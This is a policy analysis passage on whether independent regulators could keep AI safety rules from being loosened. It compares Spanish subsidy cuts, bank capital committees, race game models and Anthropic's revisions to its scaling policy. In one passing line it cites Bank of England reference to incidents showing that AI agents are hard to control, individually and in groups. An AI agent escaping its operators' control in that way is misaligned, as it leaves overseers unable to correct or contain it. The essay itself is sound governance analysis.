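In 2007, Spain introduced a scheme that offered producers of renewable electricity fixed payments over many years, and investors trusted the government and built plants. EU Reporter notes that one German solar company claimed to have a 25-year guarantee. Between 2010 and 2014, the government cut support, including for plants that were already running. UNCTAD's *Cordoba Beheer and others v. Spain*, a case record from the UN's trade and development body, also lists a 7% tax on generators' revenues among the measures that investors challenged.

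This case matches the second row of the table, in which the company builds and then loses. The Spanish government had set the payments itself instead of leaving them to an independent regulator, so the case shows what can happen without insulation rather than an insulated body failing.

Spanish courts did not help investors either, rejecting their claims entirely in virtually all cases, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Foreign investors could also turn to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments. Spain won the first case. More than 40 others were then pending, according to PV Tech's *First international lawsuit ruling in favour of Spain’s feed-in tariff cuts*, and Spain went on to lose many of them. In one, a tribunal awarded the American company NextEra €290.4 million, according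 to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*.

Arbitration awards against Spain worth more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs, were still unpaid in May 2026, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026). American courts had recognised about €688 million of awards by November 2025, according to Noriega's *US court orders Spain to pay an additional 44 million euros* (2025). But the European Commission had concluded that an award to another investor, Antin, was illegal state aid and instructed Spain not to pay it, as EU Law Live's *Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation* explains. So another authority, applying different rules, could still obstruct payment to investors who had a treaty and favourable rulings.

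Spain defends the cuts as a legitimate change of policy, and they did come during a severe recession that few people had expected in 2007. But a fixed payment over many years is valuable because it does not depend on the economy, so a government that withdraws it in the first bad recession has not kept much of the promise.

### When the public needs the protection

In all of these cases, the promise protects a company from voters who want to pay less, whereas an AI safety rule protects the public from companies that want to test less or release a model sooner. A closer parallel to the utility case would be a promise to AI companies that regulation will stay light.

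Some of this reasoning still applies when a rule protects people other than investors. A government can relax a safety rule after others have relied on it, just as it can cut a price after a company has built. A hospital might come to depend on an AI system because it expected the developer to remain under strict testing rules, then find it costly to switch when the government drops them. Levy and Spiller's safeguards are also relevant, because a testing requirement that a minister can waive is no more secure than a price the minister can cut. Gilardi identified the wish to protect a policy from the next government as one motive for delegation, and that motive does not depend on whom the policy benefits.

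Rigid promises are harder to transfer to AI safety because safety tests have to change with the models, whereas a utility's guaranteed return can stay the same for 25 years (although Jamaica's did not). A safety law could instead restrict how the rules change. For example, it could let the regulator tighten them quickly but require a long delay and published reasons before loosening them.

The bigger difference is in who enforces the promise. A cheated investor can calculate the loss, take the licence to court and refuse to build the next power station. A government that will need more power stations therefore has some reason to keep its word. The public protected by AI safety rules has no comparable contract and no investment to withhold. If a government drops a testing requirement, it may be impossible for anyone to prove harm. Voters can remove the government at the next election, but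 insulation weakens that threat because the officials who make the decision do not face the voters.

Insulation from voters makes sense for electricity prices because voters gain immediately when the government breaks its promise to investors. Most voters don't gain as directly from weaker AI testing. AI companies do, and they can lobby appointed officials as well as elected ones. They may also be less exposed to broken promises than utilities are, because a power company cannot move its plant, while an AI developer can threaten to withhold its next model from a country whose rules it dislikes.

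Close ties with the industry would endanger an AI safety body's rules, but they are less of a threat to the promise a utility regulator protects. A regulator who sympathises with the utilities may let them overcharge, but will be slow to cut prices below what investors were promised.

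## Financial stability committees: tightening rules during a boom

Bank safety rules resemble AI safety rules more closely than electricity prices do, because they protect the public from risks that companies want to take. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many governments set up committees meant to get those rules tightened when lending grew too fast. Central banks usually sit on these committees, so the committees' record helps show whether the independence that works for inflation also works for safety.

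### What the rules do

Macroprudential regulation restrains lending and risk across the whole financial system, whereas ordinary bank supervision checks whether each bank is sound. Every bank can look healthy while all of them lend against the same overpriced houses, so a fall in prices hurts them all at once.

One of the main tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, which makes banks hold extra capital in a boom. A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the buffer as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. With a 2% buffer, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra £2 billion of capital. In a recession the regulator can cut the buffer to zero, and the bank can then lose £2 billion without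 having to lend less. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), cutting the buffer helped support lending during the pandemic, while banks were less willing to use other buffers that regulators could not release.

The other main tool is a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the borrower's income or the value of the house. Lowering the limit from 90% to 80% of the value raises the minimum deposit on a £300,000 house from £30,000 to £60,000.

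These rules partly offset the extra risk that large banks take because they expect a bailout. Money and Banking therefore recommends high capital requirements, strict stress tests and a procedure for rebuilding a failing bank's capital, so that the government could refuse a bailout without causing a disaster. The equivalent on the flood plain would be a rule that houses must stand on stilts. Such a rule works even if people expect a levee, but the government still has to keep it in force when the weather is dry.

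### Taking away the punch bowl

William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1951 to 1970, gave the best-known description of this kind of work. He told investment bankers in New York on 19 October 1955, soon after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, that it was like a chaperone ordering "the punch bowl removed just when the party was really warming up". The Cato Institute notes that Martin attributed the image to another writer, though people often credit him with inventing it.

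Martin was talking about monetary policy, where central banks now have a numerical target for inflation. Financial stability has no such target. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to help "protect and enhance" the stability of the British financial system, and it has to judge for itself what that requires. It may appear to be right for years if it leaves the rules alone, whereas if it tightens them and no crisis follows, nobody can tell whether the tightening prevented one or was unnecessary.

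The harm from tightening is easy to see, though. A couple with savings of £40,000 can buy the £300,000 house under the 90% limit but not under the 80% limit, and they know which rule stopped them. A rise in interest rates affects far more people but doesn't single out any group. Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, quotes Donald Kohn, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who expects banks in good times to deny the risk and point to their profits and existing capital. Borrowers will object too, because their incomes are rising and they want to spend more.

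A government can also undo the effect of a mortgage limit without interfering with the committee that set it. Müller's example is a tax cut for house buyers. Ireland's government promised one to first-time buyers before the 2007 election, at the height of a housing boom. An independent body could therefore keep all its powers, satisfying condition 5, and still fail to restrain borrowing.

### Elections and booms

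Müller examined 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014 to find out whether elections influence these rules. The main measure records quarterly changes in the capital that banks must hold against particular kinds of loan, mostly mortgages and consumer credit, on a scale from −3 to 3. Regulators tightened slightly, by an average of 0.011 a quarter. In the quarter before an election, the figure was 0.029 lower than expected given economic conditions, which more than cancels the average tightening.

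Regulators put off tightening the rules before elections, but they seldom loosened them. The effect was concentrated before close elections, when politicians had most to gain (0.053, compared with 0.005 before other elections). It was more than twice as large as usual when credit was growing unusually fast, which is when regulators are supposed to tighten. Müller found little sign of the effect in general capital requirements, which voters are less likely to notice, and no clear evidence that regulators caught up after the vote.

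These results depend on a small number of decisions. Müller counts 51 changes in the main measure, and no tightening fell in the quarter before an election. If the changes had been spread evenly over time, only about three would have fallen in those quarters. However, when Müller replaced the election dates with random ones 1,000 times, fewer than 1% of the trials produced a result as strong, and two other datasets show a similar pattern.

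Condition 3 requires the pressure to come through elections, and Müller's results support this for mortgages and consumer credit. The effect was no stronger in countries with a few dominant banks, or where more banks had former politicians on their boards. Müller concludes that politicians were trying to please voters, not banks. That reasonably explains the timing, but banks can lobby year-round, and that steady pressure would not appear as an election cycle.

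The findings on independence are less encouraging for the commitment argument. In these countries, interest rates tended to be lower before elections where the central bank had little independence, but not where it was highly independent. Yet central bank independence made hardly any difference to the election cycle in macroprudential rules, even where the central bank was in charge of them. Müller did find that the cycle disappeared in countries whose financial stability committee could carry out policy itself, though few committees had that power. The cycle also seemed to disappear where bank supervisors were politically independent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The journal version, *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Müller 2023), reports a stronger cycle where regulators have close ties to politicians.

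Historical evidence suggests the problem is much older than these committees. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, used historians' accounts to compare government policy in ten famous booms and crashes, beginning with the South Sea Bubble of 1720. In most of them, governments weakened the rules or their enforcement during the boom, and often subsidised credit as well. The crash usually brought a new government and stricter rules, which did not always survive the next boom. Britain's Bubble Act, for example, banned companies from selling shares to the public without Parliament's approval. It lasted about a century, until Parliament repealed it under intense lobbying at the height of the 1825 bubble.

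Because Dagher chose only booms that ended in crisis, the study cannot show how often governments loosen the rules without a crisis following. It also cannot separate cause from effect, since a boom may encourage deregulation as well as result from it. But it shows that strict rules adopted after a crisis can be temporary. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions explain the difference.

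Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) offer a possible explanation in *Regulatory Cycles*. In their model, voters cannot easily tell competent politicians from incompetent ones, so competent politicians take risks with financial regulation to signal their ability. This can make the rules too loose in good times even though nobody is corrupt, just as the government means well in the flood-plain example.

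### Which committees use the buffer

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for banks to build up reserves in good times. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, examined how 58 countries responded. The number with a financial stability committee rose from 12 before the financial crisis to 47 in 2017. Edge and Liang classed only 13 of these committees as relatively strong, based on whether each had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting procedure and tools to act. Those tools could include the power to tell another agency either to act or to explain publicly why it would not.

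An earlier count by the same economists, which Brookings summarises, covered 41 committees. Two could set policy themselves, and 11 could issue "comply or explain" directives. The rest could do little more than discuss risks and share information. Edge and Liang suspect that many governments created committees mainly to show voters that they had responded to the crisis.

Only 14 countries had used the boom-time buffer by May 2019. Countries with the strongest committees were about three times as likely to use it as those with the weakest, and they responded more to rapid growth in credit. Committees of four or more agencies did worse than a single agency, probably because so many members found it hard to agree.

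The chance of using the buffer was around 45 to 50% where a committee or the finance ministry set it, or where a committee had a formal right to advise on it. The chance was a third as high where the existing bank regulator decided, whether or not that regulator was part of the central bank. This is the most awkward result for supporters of insulation. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), also finds that an increase is more likely when a committee or finance ministry makes the decision.

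So countries where elected politicians were closer to the decision used the buffer more. Edge and Liang suggest that this is because existing regulators were used to looking at individual banks, while a newly responsible body had to set up a process for judging the whole system. Müller says it is also possible that ministers who share in a decision are less likely to undo it with taxes or subsidies. Neither explanation requires politicians to be more far-sighted than regulators.

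So few countries used the buffer that the exact probabilities deserve little weight. Governments that wanted strict rules may also have created strong committees, in which case the committees did not cause the stricter rules. Edge and Liang tried to account for this by controlling for how badly each country's banks suffered in the crisis, and the differences remained. The data also end about ten years after the crisis, when finance ministers still had good reason to fear another one. They might behave differently late in a long boom.

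The same study found that the strength of the committee made no difference to a second rule, a capital surcharge for the largest banks. International standards largely fix the surcharge by formula, and regulators set it once, whereas somebody has to decide to raise the buffer during each boom. This suggests that fixed rules can be useful, which is easy to miss when comparing independent bodies with political ones. The usual failure before elections is not tightening, so a rule that tightens automatically when some threshold is crossed would avoid the most difficult decision. An AI law could likewise require stricter tests for any model that reaches a stated level of ability, though regulators would need a reliable way to measure that ability.

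### Looser bank rules in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England's committee set its first benchmark for bank capital in 2015, at about 14% of risk-weighted assets for the system as a whole. Other estimates of the best level were higher. The committee chose a lower figure partly because it intended to use the boom-time buffer actively, and it has acknowledged that the benchmark would otherwise have been materially higher. It therefore accepted a lower permanent requirement based on a promise about its own future behaviour.

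In December 2025 it reduced the benchmark to about 13%. The Bank of England said that banks' loans had become less risky on average, some large banks had become less important to the financial system, and new international standards would soon improve how risk is measured. It judged that the new level was within the range likely to support long-run growth, though towards the lower end.

These are legitimate reasons for changing a rule, and condition 1 excludes relaxations that follow from new information. But outsiders would find the reasons hard to check. The fall in average risk weights had already reduced the capital implied by the old benchmark by around £60 billion. The Bank also expected requirements to fall to about 13% once the new standards took effect, so the committee moved its benchmark to the level requirements were about to reach. A central bank would need to give a fuller justification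 if it changed its inflation target to match its forecast.

In July 2026 the Bank published plans for a "broad reform" of capital rules while warning of growing economic risks (Norman, 2026, *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*). On 28 October the Chancellor, John Healey, wrote to the Bank's Governor to welcome the reforms and ask for them "as quickly as possible". In the letter, published in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), Healey also said he expected further proposals, particularly on overlapping requirements for domestic lending. The committee was also to aim for wider access to home ownership, provided this did not endanger stability.

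Four weeks later the committee announced plans to lower the requirements for domestic lending. This would reduce major banks' requirements by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets in normal times, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The committee reasoned that its 2% buffer already covered some of the same risks. On the same day, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that several weaknesses in the financial system were now more likely to cause trouble at once, partly because complex and opaque financing for AI was growing rapidly. Bonds issued by the companies that run the largest data centres were likely to exceed $305 billion in 2026, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

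In December 2025, ten months before the Chancellor's letter, the Bank had promised to examine the overlap. It kept the buffer at 2%, and the committee warned that cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability". The evidence therefore does not establish that the Chancellor dictated the outcome. But the Chancellor did not need to override anyone, because the law makes support for the government's economic policy a secondary objective of the committee, after stability, and lets the Treasury define that policy and make recommendations. The letter's main arguments were about growth and competition with other countries, and these pressures can continue long after an election.

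American regulators moved in the same direction in November 2025, when the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies finalised looser leverage rules for the largest banks. Leverage rules require banks to hold capital in proportion to everything they own, however safe, to guard against mistakes in measuring risk. The agencies argued that the old rules had too often been the main limit on banks and had discouraged low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. As in Britain, the regulators presented the change as a technical correction, and it may have been one. Müller lists earlier American decisions that also came during an expansion, including a higher size threshold for the strictest rules, announced six months before the 2018 midterm elections.

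### The "technoprudential" proposal

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* governing AI much as the world governs finance. They called the idea technoprudentialism, and Bremmer summarised it in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* It aims to find and reduce risks to global stability before they cause harm, without stifling innovation or getting caught up in everyday politics. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, describes financial regulators as "operating largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises how much depends on them.

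Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets out a plan with three parts. A scientific panel like the one on climate change would establish the facts. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board that coordinates national financial authorities, would look for dangers and organise the response. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would agree on an arms-control regime, which could monitor advanced chips and data centres.

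The record of macroprudential policy does not support this picture of finance. Regulators in many countries delayed tightening before elections, and most governments responded to an international call for action by creating committees with little power. The Financial Stability Board cannot order any country to raise a capital buffer. International standards have worked better for fixed requirements, such as the capital surcharge on large banks, so the proposal is more plausible for minimum rules than for decisions a board must make during a boom.

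AI also differs from finance in ways that affect how well such a body could work. Financial regulators judge stability indirectly, from lending, house prices and bank capital, and they have long records of what happened before earlier crises. AI regulators have no measure as standard as a capital ratio, and Bremmer expects new abilities to appear unexpectedly as models grow. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because failures can come to light before a catastrophe. The Bank of England cites recent incidents that illustrated how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups. A regulator could use such incidents as warnings if companies report them.

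Mistakes are also easier to correct in finance than in AI. A regulator can raise a buffer it set too low, and although a banking crisis does lasting damage, governments can rebuild the banks. But once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall every copy. Bremmer argues that released models "can and will be everywhere". The cycle Dagher describes, in which governments loosen rules in a boom and restore them after the crash, would therefore be more dangerous for AI. This strengthens the case for a lasting commitment, at least for downloadable models, since a company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

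Finance has no single world authority either, but national regulators have a lot of power over their banks because a bank needs a licence and, in a panic, may need emergency loans from the central bank. AI developers do not depend on the state in the same way, which makes Eurasia Group's comparison between large technology companies and systemically important banks misleading. Control over chips and data centres might give governments similar power, but the United States and China would have to cooperate, and Bremmer describes each as more afraid of falling behind the other than of the technology. Insulating a board from voters in one country would not reduce that rivalry.

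Financial regulators have also benefited from the memory of past crises. The G20 made its call in 2009, just after governments had spent enormous sums rescuing banks, and Edge and Liang found that the severity of a country's banking losses was related to whether it later used the buffer. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Bremmer and Suleyman want institutions in place before one happens, which is sensible if the damage could be irreversible. But governments would have to create them without the public support that followed the banking collapse.

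## Whether frontier AI safety is a time-inconsistency problem

A government that relaxes AI safety rules may be giving in to the kind of temptation that independent central banks are meant to resist, but it may also have different reasons. An insulated body would help in only some of these cases.

| Why a government relaxes the rule | Example | What an insulated body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Developers expected a delay and did not prepare, so enforcing the rule now would be disruptive | Make the deadline believable, so that developers prepare |
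| A race with other states | A rival country has no such rule, and its developers are catching up | Keep the rule, which may or may not influence the rival |
| A new government with other values | Voters elect a party that never thought the rule worth its cost | Keep the rule against the voters' wishes |
| New evidence | The required tests turn out not to detect dangerous abilities | Change the rule, if its mandate allows this |
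| Lobbying | Developers persuade ministers to drop a test they don't want to pay for | Resist, unless the companies win it over too |

Kydland and Prescott's argument concerns only time inconsistency, which can be hard to recognise because a government that relaxes a rule will usually claim to have learned something. It helps to ask whether the government could have predicted the relaxation when it adopted the rule, and would have wanted to prevent it. Any minister can predict that developers will ask for more time as a deadline approaches, but not that a particular test will prove useless.

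There is still a case for insulation if AI safety is not a time-inconsistency problem. In *The Committee on Climate Change*, McGregor, Swales and Winning discuss "political pandering", in which a government facing re-election chooses popular policies over better ones. They treat favours to a powerful industry as a special case, and argue that pandering can justify delegation even if no promise is at stake. But this argument depends on officials knowing better than voters, which is harder to defend in a democracy than helping a government keep its own promise.

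### A deadline that nobody prepares for

Suppose a law requires AI developers to have safety tests and incident reporting in place by a certain date. Preparing costs them 2. If the government enforces the law and they are not ready, they lose 10 in fines and withdrawn products. The government gains 4 by enforcing the law on a prepared industry, but loses 6 by enforcing it on an unprepared one, because people lose services they rely on. If it delays, it loses 3 whether or not the industry is prepared.

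| | The government enforces | The government delays |
|---|---|---|
| Firms prepare | Firms −2, government 4 | Firms −2, government −3 |
| Firms do not prepare | Firms −10, government −6 | Firms 0, government −3 |

If the firms have not prepared by the deadline, the government would rather lose 3 than 6, so it delays. The firms expect this, so they save 2 by not preparing. The government ends up with −3 when it could have had 4, although its aims never changed and it learned nothing new. Delay here is equivalent to building the levee in the flood plain example.

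If the date were binding, the firms would prepare, since they would lose 2 by preparing and 10 by being unprepared, and the government would get its 4. The date does not have to be certain. A firm will prepare if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the date will be enforced, since a one-in-five chance of losing 10 is as bad as losing 2. An insulated body could therefore be useful even if it could be overruled. A government could also make its threat believable by ensuring that a delay would lower its own payoff by at least another 3, perhaps because it would have to pass a new law in public.

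Firms are more likely to stay unprepared and force a delay when there are only a few of them. A small firm cannot cause a delay by being unprepared on its own. If it expects the others to prepare, it should expect enforcement and prepare too, so an industry of many small firms might meet the deadline without any special commitment. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and some are large enough that enforcement against even one of them would be disruptive.

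The example assumes that firms can be ready if they choose. If officials have not finished the technical standards, even a firm that believes in the deadline may be unable to prepare, and a binding date would raise the government's loss from 3 to 6. Whether the European Union's postponement of parts of its AI Act fits the example depends largely on whether firms could have been ready in time.

### The argument in carbon policy

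Economists have already extended the commitment argument from inflation to environmental rules. A high carbon tax encourages firms to invest in low-carbon technology, but once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win an election. Mash, Helm and Hepburn (2003), in *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, point out that firms that expect this will not invest. Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, attribute the problem to the combination of conflicting objectives, irreversible energy investments and the government's freedom to change taxes or permits afterwards, and propose an energy and carbon agency to solve it.

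A government is tempted to cut a carbon tax after firms have built wind farms, because the wind farms will keep running anyway, whereas it is tempted to delay a safety deadline because firms have not done what it wanted. The carbon problem is therefore closer to hold-up, as in Spain's treatment of solar investors. Hold-up would apply to AI if relaxing the rules destroyed the value of large investments, such as an unusually secure data centre or a company built to audit models. Much testing work is less exposed, since a developer can move its staff and computers to other tasks.

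Britain adopted a much weaker arrangement than the one Helm and colleagues wanted. Its Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Committee on Climate Change, which recommends limits on emissions and monitors the government's progress. McGregor and colleagues describe it as the inverse of the committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England. The Bank takes its goal from the government and decides how to reach it, whereas the climate committee advises on the goal and has no policy tools to reach it. McGregor and colleagues suggest that the committee could manage a carbon tax, but think politicians are highly unlikely to hand over full control of something like fuel prices. An AI institute that tests models and publishes advice is in much the same position as the climate committee.

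A domestic agency also cannot deal with the international side of carbon policy alone, because each country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own. British ministers hoped that strict targets at home would encourage other countries to follow. Whether a similar hope makes sense for AI depends on what a rival gains by not following.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose strict or lax AI safety rules. The table gives the result for one of them under two assumptions, and the other state faces the same numbers.

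| This state | Its rival | If laxity always pays | If matching a strict rival pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3 | 3 |
| Lax | Strict | 4 | 2 |
| Lax | Lax | 1 | 1 |
| Strict | Lax | 0 | 0 |

If each state does better by being lax whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose one state sets up an insulated body that keeps its rules strict. The other state still prefers 4 to 3 and stays lax, so the committed state gets 0 instead of 1, even though the body works as its designers intended.

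The result changes if the payoff from being lax against a strict rival is only 2. A state should then be strict if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be strict too, but mistrust can keep both states lax, with a payoff of 1 each. If one state visibly commits to being strict, it removes that doubt, and its rival will be strict too because 3 is better than 2. This works only if the rival government can see that the rules are enforced and hard to undo.

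A conditional promise would work even in the prisoner's dilemma. If a state could commit to being strict only while its rival was strict, the rival would get 3 for being strict and 1 for being lax. But the state would have to observe its rival's behavior and respond quickly, which is hard to reconcile with an insulated regulator. Such a regulator is meant to hold domestic rules steady, while a government conducting foreign policy needs to be able to threaten to change them.

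### What the race models assume

Which table column is closer to the truth depends mainly on how much each side fears a disaster that would harm both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so each state does as little of it as possible. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a later one. But its security formula has no term for a shared disaster, which makes this result almost inevitable.

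Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, did include the disaster. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is then safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself, each chooses

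s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero. A higher µ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026), shows that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

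Other models suggest that whether private and common interests conflict depends on the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which cutting corners yields a higher payoff in every round. Without risk, two players who always cut corners would each expect a payoff of 68, compared with 59 for two careful players. On these figures, careful play is better for the pair only if a player who always cuts corners has more than about a 13% chance of losing everything.

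Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a short race between developers who copy those who do well. Careless developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If they are one and a half times as fast, carelessness is better for the group when the risk of a setback is below 33%, and developers choose safety without being told to when it is above 78%. A safety rule improves the outcome only between these figures, and below 33% it may do harm by slowing useful work.

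Those percentages should not guide policy directly, because welfare in the model is the average benefit to the developers. Han and colleagues checked that the results hold when a setback also hurts other developers, but their model leaves out harm to everyone else. Few members of the public would accept a one-in-three chance of disaster so that AI companies could finish sooner.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time, continually choosing how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they can sustain a slower pace and not an endless race, even though each cares only about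 its own profits. In between, either outcome is possible, which resembles the case where matching is worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, firms are more likely to slow down if they give more weight to the future. If the same is true of governments, a leader who thinks only of the next election will be more inclined to race, and a body with a longer horizon could make restraint easier. This is the most promising link between insulation and the race, but the model contains no voters or regulators, and one patient government might still face an impatient rival.

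The models differ on whether information about capabilities reduces risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two fully hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, and stays there if they also know each other's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's move. States and companies can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide here, and it supports requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased AI models can do.

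*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. It assumes that racing leads to catastrophe 15% of the time. If the states regard a catastrophe as far worse than losing the race, both pause. If they fear the rival more, both race. In a middle case, both would prefer a joint pause, but each has to trust the other.

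In the fourth case modeled by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state finds it worthwhile to pause, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. This is a serious problem for a leading state that wants to commit itself. The outcome in practice depends on how governments judge the danger, which the model cannot be used to determine. The researchers cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that the perceived danger is rising. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

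### Companies that rely on each other

A national law can bind all the companies that operate in its own market, though it cannot bind a foreign state. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, such as healthcare. Both would gain if both invested more in safety, but each is tempted to leave the work to the other. Minimum standards for both companies, set at the right level, can improve safety and raise both their profits. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a "commitment device" because each company can rely on the other to do its part.

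A weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule would. Suppose the law sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist, no higher than the product would have reached anyway. The general-purpose developer can then do less, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. A government that weakens a law by exempting general-purpose developers could therefore do more damage than one that repeals it.

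This model assumes that the government will enforce the standards it announces, so the government has no temptation to resist. The companies' need for a commitment is a reason to have a law, but an insulated regulator becomes useful only if the companies also doubt that the government will keep enforcing that law.

### Anthropic's safety pledge

Companies have also made safety promises, and these can weaken without an election, as Anthropic's did. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that required it to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached specified dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not apply those safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that implied promise.

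When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

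Anthropic's explanation cites both new evidence and a race. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, puts more weight on the evidence. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says the revision's main purpose was to correct design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new.

The case still looks partly like time inconsistency. A threat to pause can be useful before anyone has to carry it out. Anthropic says the policy led it to build stronger defences against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky describes how the policy got busy teams across the company to cooperate on them. But if the company can't build a later safeguard, the threat has already failed to produce it, and carrying out the pause would be costly. Karnofsky expects public goals, and the embarrassment of missing them, to still provide a strong incentive, but accepts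 that it may be weaker than the threat of having to stop training models.

Anthropic had also loosened some requirements earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level's security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats did not justify protection against such people. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient. Either explanation could be right for any single change, but the company can rewrite the promises that constrain it, because its chief executive and another officer propose changes and its board approves them.

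A strict promise can also distort the judgement that triggers it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the opposite finding could have required a very damaging pause. Although Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, the danger is a good argument for having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. That person would need to be independent of the developers, whether or not they were also insulated from ministers.

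Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to make a strong argument that the model is safe. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match them. Conditional promises of this kind could solve the prisoner's dilemma, although Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold.

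Karnofsky does not think the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If such a company prefers an unrestrained race even to mutual restraint, a conditional promise will not change its behaviour, but a binding law might.

Outside opinion was divided. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that an older clause had already allowed it to weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat, but conclude that admitting the limits of a promise is better than maintaining one the company will not honour. They add that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for strong regulation.

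### The value of being able to change the rule

Anthropic's experience also supports an objection to the whole commitment argument, which is that early AI rules may be wrong and a government that has bound itself to them will find them harder to correct. Karnofsky came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than they seem, and that a bad one can make staff satisfy its wording while neglecting more useful work. Evidence can also lag behind the technology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models raised biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

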